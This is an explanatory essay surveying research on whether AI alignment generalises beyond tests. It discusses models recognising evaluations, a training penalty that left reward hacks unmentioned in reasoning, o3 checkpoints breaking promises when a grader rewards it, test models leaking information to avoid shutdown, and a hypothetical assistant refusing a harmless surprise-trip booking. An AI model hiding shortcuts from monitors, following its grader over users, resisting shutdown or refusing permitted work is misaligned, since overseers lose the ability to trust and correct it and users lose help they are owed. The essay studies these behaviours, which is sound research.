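Models can learn to recognize tests without safety training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open-weight models with between 7 and 49 billion parameters, and followed the Olmo models through each stage of training. Awareness was already present after pretraining. Fine-tuning strengthened it, and it then stayed about the same. But changing the internal signal for "this is a test" affected behavior more at each successive stage. Similar amounts of internal awareness can therefore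 affect behavior differently, depending on the training that follows.

### A penalty on the wrong thing

Written reasoning is still one of the best sources of evidence about why a model did something, but training can make it less reliable. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally affected the model's reasoning. According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning over the run, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned also rose, from 11.2% to 36.4%.

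Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 in the same number of tasks at the end. The number it did not mention would have risen about fourfold, from 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80. The model would still have mentioned most of its shortcuts. Someone who monitored only the vocabulary would have seen a large improvement.

In a similar run where the penalty could not depend on the reasoning, talk about hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause.

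The run was not used for any released model, and it doesn't show that the model intended to hide anything. Mentioning a shortcut lost points, and reinforcement learning makes any output that loses points less common. A similar process could make evidence about evaluation awareness less reliable. If training happened to penalize remarks about being tested, a model could stop making them and still recognize the tests.

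### How artificial are these cases?

Someone could object that researchers had to work hard to produce most of these failures. Dubiński and colleagues call their own experiments a toy setting. Khursheed and colleagues describe the training on disguised harmful requests as "very contrived", because it directly rewarded the behavior they wanted to demonstrate and half the training prompts contained the trigger. In the experiment by Jose and Stastny, every programming problem rewarded cheating, and no developer would choose to train a model this way.

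I think the objection is right about how common such failures are, but not about what the tests can detect. To find out whether a blood test misses a disease, a medical researcher will try it on patients known to have the disease. If most of them test negative, it is a poor test for that disease, however unusual the patients were. The experiment doesn't show how common the disease is in the general population.

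The eight ordinary questions were a poor test in this sense. Suppose a model with a hidden trigger passes them 98% of the time and a sound model passes 99% of the time. Hidden triggers would then be almost as common among the models that pass as among all the models tested, whether that share is 1 in 100 or half. A pass is therefore very little evidence about hidden triggers, and a developer who reports one needs some other reason to think such triggers are rare.

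Rates may be lower in practice. The effects shrank when models trained on their own responses, when their training examples included reasoning, or when they later saw thousands of harmless examples, and developers do all three. But a few of the results appeared without anyone planting a fault. Anthropic's evaluations found unmentioned test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, a released model, and Google found its silent hacks in an existing training run. Neither result shows that a released model behaves worse when nobody is testing it.

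Researchers would have to study conversations from real use to measure how often that happens, and even there, rare cues would be hard to find. If a cue occurs in one conversation in 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of not including it.

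## What evidence would show that aligned behavior will carry over?

A random sample of real conversations can show how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, but not why it behaves well the rest of the time. One model might avoid lying for its users' sake and another because lying has lowered its score. The two could act very differently once lying raises their scores. To tell such explanations apart, researchers need experiments in which each explanation predicts a different result.

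### Following the user or the grader

In reinforcement learning, a grader is the program that scores a model's outputs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and adapts its behavior to what it believes the grader rewards.

A model can seek reward without cheating. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) describes a model that could pass a coding task by writing the expected outputs directly into its program. It reasons that a grader would probably catch this, so it solves the task properly. This model would pass a test for cheating, even though it behaved well only because it expected to be caught otherwise.

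A reward-seeking model and one that serves its users behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues had to make the model believe that the grader rewarded something different from what users wanted. They used synthetic document training rather than stating this in the prompt, because a capable model might take the prompt for a test and do whatever it thinks the testers hope to see.

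The first experiments concerned choices of programming style with no right answer, such as whether to build a Python list with a one-line "comprehension" or a longer loop. One copy of a model was trained on documents in which OpenAI's grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. A second copy was trained on documents with the preferences reversed. Each copy's training set contained about 9,200 documents, or 20 million tokens. The documents covered only what graders and users like and never showed an AI acting on those preferences, so neither copy had any behavior to imitate.

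Let R₁ be the share of programs in which the first copy uses comprehensions, and R₂ the share for the second copy. The contrastive gap is

R₁ − R₂.

The gap is positive if the model follows the grader, negative if it follows users, and zero if it ignores both. A share that starts near 0% or 100% has little room to move, so the researchers usually report the gap in log-odds, ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂)).

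The documents need to describe a conflict between what the grader wants and what users want. If they covered only the grader, a helpful model might infer that users like comprehensions too. Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem in an earlier design. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that EU law requires comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must support EU law and started writing comprehensions.

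To check the method against known answers, they also trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please.

### A promise kept for the grader's sake

Højmark and colleagues then examined checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training) from a run of OpenAI's o3 that trained only for capabilities, with no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints followed the grader's style preferences more. The checkpoints' choices changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

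In another experiment, the model had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. In the documents, the grader preferred one choice and OpenAI's leadership preferred the other.

| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

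The gap grew from 16 points to 78, or from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. The later checkpoint's honesty depended on what it believed about the grader, and it disappeared when the documents reversed that belief. Someone who tested only the copy that believed its grader rewards honesty would have missed this, because that copy kept its word 91% of the time. These checkpoints are not the released o3, which had safety training. The documents may also have lowered both rates of promise-breaking by drawing attention to honesty, since the earlier checkpoint broke its promise less often after reading either set than before.

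If a model passes this test by siding with its users or developers, that is good evidence that it wasn't following that grader on those tasks. It could still be seeking approval in a less obvious way. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 interpreted the conflict between the grader and users as a test and wrote the code that users preferred. The method also can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to avoid being modified. Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested, which mostly involved coding.

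Not every model trained by reinforcement learning becomes more reward-seeking. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on versions of Olmo 3 from before and after its reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. Olmo may not have learned to follow its grader. In any such experiment, the documents may also have failed to change the beliefs the model acts on. In early trials, Højmark and colleagues found models that could answer questions about the documents but didn't use the information when they wrote code. A null result is therefore convincing only if a model known to follow its grader shows a clear gap after reading the same documents.

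### Why training makes a trait more common

If reinforcement learning made o3 more attentive to its grader, developers would want to know which part of the training caused this. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a way to measure the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. Researchers have mostly argued about these pressures qualitatively, and measurements would let them test those arguments.

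*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to support the hypothesis that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. Even if a model rarely reasons about reward at first, enough variety in its tasks can make such reasoning dominant by the end of training. The standard advice is to train on a wider range of situations, which should eliminate tricks that work in only a few of them. But that variety may also favor reward-seeking, which works wherever there is a grader.

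Training can also spread a trait that the grader ignores. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyzes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes the average of a trait. In its simplest form, training multiplies the probability of each possible output by a factor w, and these factors average 1. If z measures how strongly an output shows the trait, the average level of the trait changes by

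Δz̄ = Cov(w, z),

the covariance between the factor and the trait. The trait therefore spreads if outputs that show it tend to gain probability, for whatever reason.

Training with a grader that checks only whether answers are right can also make a model frank about its uncertainty more often. In a hypothetical case, 40% of a model's answers before training are right and frank about any uncertainty, 10% are wrong and frank, 20% are right and overconfident, and 30% are wrong and overconfident. One stage of training multiplies the probability of right answers by 1.25 and of wrong answers by 0.625, which raises the share of frank answers from 50% to 56.25%.

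*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* simulated 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each, keeping the reward function the same while varying the link between a trait and the rewarded quality. The trait rose when the link was positive and fell when it was negative. An honesty gain that arose this way might not survive a change of task. If frank answers on the new task were wrong more often than overconfident ones, training with the same grader would remove the frankness.

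### The same documents without the values

Synthetic documents about an AI's values also teach a model a format, a prose style and a way of approaching problems. Any of these might lower misbehavior on tests. In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) built a control that shares all three.

Claude Opus 5 wrote two sets of text, each with about 18,000 documents and 45 million tokens. The first set drew on Claude's constitution, and the second on a handbook about working carefully, which has nothing to do with values. Both sets consisted of advice conversations and stories about AIs, and were drafted, rewritten and filtered in nearly identical steps.

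For each set, the researchers trained a low-rank adapter, a small collection of changes to a model's parameters that they can add or remove. They then subtracted one from the other:

ΔW = ΔW(constitution) − ΔW(handbook).

If training on both sets made the model write in long, patient paragraphs, both adapters contain that change, and it should roughly cancel. The remaining difference should come mostly from the constitution's content.

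The main tests used Qwen3.5-4B, a small model. In staged conversations that tested for five kinds of misaligned behavior, the constitution adapter lowered misalignment, and the difference between the two adapters lowered it more. In other scenarios, the model had tools such as email and could leak embarrassing information to reach its goal or avoid a shutdown. The constitution adapter and the difference each eliminated nearly all the leaks. Effects in three other model families were somewhat smaller and more variable.

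Format and style are therefore a poor explanation for these gains, but the subject of the documents might explain them. A handbook about careful work barely covers moral choices, so the constitution documents may have helped by making such choices more salient. OpenAI's researchers suggested the same explanation when documents about good and bad AIs had similar effects. To test whether the gains came from salience or from the constitution's values, researchers would need a third set of documents, based on an equally detailed constitution with different values.

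Subtraction can also have its own effect. If the handbook made the model more likely to finish its tasks, subtracting that change would make it less likely to finish them, which might reduce leaks regardless of what the constitution taught. This can't be the whole explanation, because the constitution adapter worked without subtraction.

Lowet and Kurzeja also pushed the model's activations in a single direction associated with refusing harmful requests. This too lowered misalignment in the staged conversations, so improving that score doesn't require anything as complex as a set of values. The push did less to prevent leaks than the adapters did, which makes the leak results better evidence that the documents taught the model more than a readiness to refuse.

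### Predicting which values will change

Researchers can come up with an explanation for almost any pattern of gains after a training run, but a prediction made before training is harder to get right by accident. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on one value has predictable effects on its other values.

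Researchers took 66 values from Claude's constitution and trained separate copies of four open-weight models, each on a single value. They compared two training methods on the 49 values for which they had enough data. To measure the effects, they generated more than 11,000 scenarios in which two values conflict. For example, a model might have to choose between telling a friend that her novel is dull and sparing her feelings. Another language model scored how well each choice fitted the value in question.

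Let a be a model's average score for a value before training and a′ its average afterward, both between 0 and 1. The generalization score is

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the average rose or stayed the same, and

G = (a′ − a) / a if it fell.

Suppose that training on honesty raises the average for fairness from 0.60 to 0.70. The most it could have risen is 0.40, so G = 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25, or a quarter of the possible gain. If the average had instead fallen to 0.45, it would have dropped 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, so G would be −0.15 / 0.60 = −0.25. With 49 trained values and 66 measured ones, each combination of model and method gives 3,234 scores.

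Before any of this training, the researchers represented each value, such as honesty or fairness, as a list of numbers. They then tested whether more similar values had higher generalization scores. When the numbers came from written descriptions of the values, similarity barely predicted the scores, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Similarity predicted them much better when the numbers came from the model's activations, with a rank correlation of 0.45 for the best methods. One of these methods compares the model's average activations for responses that support a value and responses that oppose it.

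The highest correlation that any similarity measure could achieve was about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while transfer can be stronger in one direction. For example, training on honesty may help fairness more than training on fairness helps honesty.

If we assume the numbers roughly follow a bell curve, we can convert these correlations into the chance of correctly picking which of two random pairs of values has the higher generalization score. That chance is 50% by guessing, about 52% using the written descriptions, and about 65% using the activations. It would be about 86% using the best possible similarity measure.

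Asymmetry can't account for the difference between 65% and 86%. Some of it may be noise in the scores, or accidents of what each training set contained. The rest would be real side effects that current methods fail to predict. Such effects can be undesirable. In an earlier study cited by Liu and colleagues, training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. A developer who trains a model on honesty can therefore guess better than chance which other values will improve, but still has to test them.

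Accurate predictions would be evidence that training did more than make every answer sound better, because an equal improvement everywhere would leave no pattern to predict. But a shared tone could still explain the pattern. Honest and humble responses may produce similar activations because both contain phrases like "I'm not sure", and a model could learn to use such phrases without learning either value.

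### What models predict about themselves

It would be much easier to ask a model how it will behave. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested how well models predict their own behavior on nine evaluations, using twelve model setups from six companies. One evaluation measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, separately for each academic subject. The researchers asked the models to predict such rates and correlated the predictions with their actual behavior.

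| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model's answers about itself, given only a description | 0.04 |
| Its answers about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answers about "capable AI agents in general", given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, averaged, given the same questions | 0.35 |

The comparison between 0.24 and 0.35 is slightly unfair, since averaging several models' answers cancels some of their random errors. In a comparison without this problem, a model's answers correlated only 0.02 more strongly with its own behavior than with the behavior of other models. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models draw on a general theory of how AI assistants behave. Larger models had a better theory but didn't know themselves any better.

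The models also flattered themselves. They predicted rates of harmful behavior that were 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

On some evaluations, all the models struggled with the same subjects, so there was little for a model to know about itself that wasn't also true of the others. On tests of whether agents follow a company's policies, most of the reliable variation was specific to each model, but the models still predicted it poorly. However, they had seen only the opening of each of those tasks, and it is hard to predict how a long interaction will go.

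Given these results, a model's statement that it values honesty is very weak evidence that it is honest. A model that often misleads people could make the same statement, based on text about AI assistants in its training data.

### Test scores and ordinary use

Psychologists say that a test has predictive validity if its scores predict behavior outside the test. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, measured this for attitudes to risk in 54 language models, using three kinds of evaluation:

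- surveys with questions such as whether the subject is willing to take risks compared with others;
- lotteries, such as a choice between $8 for certain and a 50% chance of $20;
- dilemmas that people had written, for example about paying to retrain for a new career, where another model judged how risky the advice was.

Models whose survey answers were more cautious gave more cautious advice about the dilemmas, but their lottery choices did not predict their advice. Similarly, human participants' survey answers predicted which advice they preferred, and their lottery choices did not. Surveys and lotteries both look like tests of risk preference, so someone who had read only the questions might have expected both to be predictive.

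Surveys are a form of self-report, but their success is compatible with the finding that models know little about themselves, because the two studies compared different things. Fish and colleagues asked which models are more cautious than others, while Blandfort and Pawar asked in which situations a given model behaves worse. A model could accurately report that it is cautious without being able to predict where its caution will fail. Models may also have less reason to distort their answers about risk than their answers about lying or breaking rules.

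Written advice is closer to ordinary use than a survey is, but giving advice is still different from acting. The relationship between survey answers and advice could also weaken if developers trained on the surveys, because a model can learn to answer them cautiously without changing its advice. A comparable study of honesty would give many models the same tests and compare their scores with how often each model misleads real users.

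### What "the model learned honesty" would require

A hypothetical travel company trains its booking assistant on advice conversations about honesty. It then tests the assistant on 400 new conversations with imaginary customers, using a language model to check each reply. The share of misleading replies falls from 30% to 8%, and the company announces that the model learned honesty. That claim could mean several things, and each needs different evidence.

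| What the company might claim | Results it would need | Explanations these results would remove | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance: the assistant misleads customers in about 8% of conversations like those tested | Similar rates from several training runs, on conversations kept out of training, when people who know the facts check the replies | A lucky run, leaked test items, a checker that favors a careful tone | Other subjects, and conduct outside tests |
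| Performance in use: it misleads real customers about as rarely | A low rate in a random sample of real bookings | Good conduct only when a prompt looks like a test | Rare cues that the sample missed |
| Mechanism: it works out whether a reply would create a false belief, and avoids the reply if so | Honest replies whatever it believes its grader rewards; a gain that survives subtraction of a matched control; an internal signal for "misleading" that changes the replies when researchers alter it | Pleasing the grader, learning a format or style, information that the model holds but doesn't use | Whether it does the same outside travel |
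| Understanding: it grasps what is wrong with misleading people and applies this wherever it matters | Success, predicted in advance, on kinds of deception absent from training, such as true statements chosen to mislead; no objection to fiction or surprise parties; honesty that persists through later training on other tasks | A rule that covers only bookings, a habit of disclosing everything | Situations nobody thought to test, and the dispute over whether such evidence could ever be enough |

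So far, the company has only part of the evidence for the first row. It then tries the contrastive test on two copies of the assistant. One copy reads documents in which the grader rewards completed bookings and the managers want the truth. The other reads documents in which the grader rewards the truth and the managers want completed bookings. In 400 conversations each, the first copy misleads customers 31% of the time and the second 6%.

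A gap of 25 points is far too large for chance, and it contradicts the mechanism claim. The original 8% can still be accurate for conversations like those tested, as long as the assistant keeps believing that honesty earns points. The company can publish that figure, but it has no basis for saying that the assistant would stay honest if it came to believe that its grader rewarded sales.

If the two rates had been 9% and 7%, the gap could have been due to chance. The company could then have dropped reward-seeking as an explanation for the assistant's conduct on bookings, provided that the same documents produced a large gap in an assistant it had deliberately trained to please the grader. It would still have needed to run the control for format and style and look for the internal signal before making the mechanism claim. If the assistant refused to help a customer book a surprise trip for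 her husband because it meant keeping a secret from him, that would count against the understanding claim without changing the 8%.
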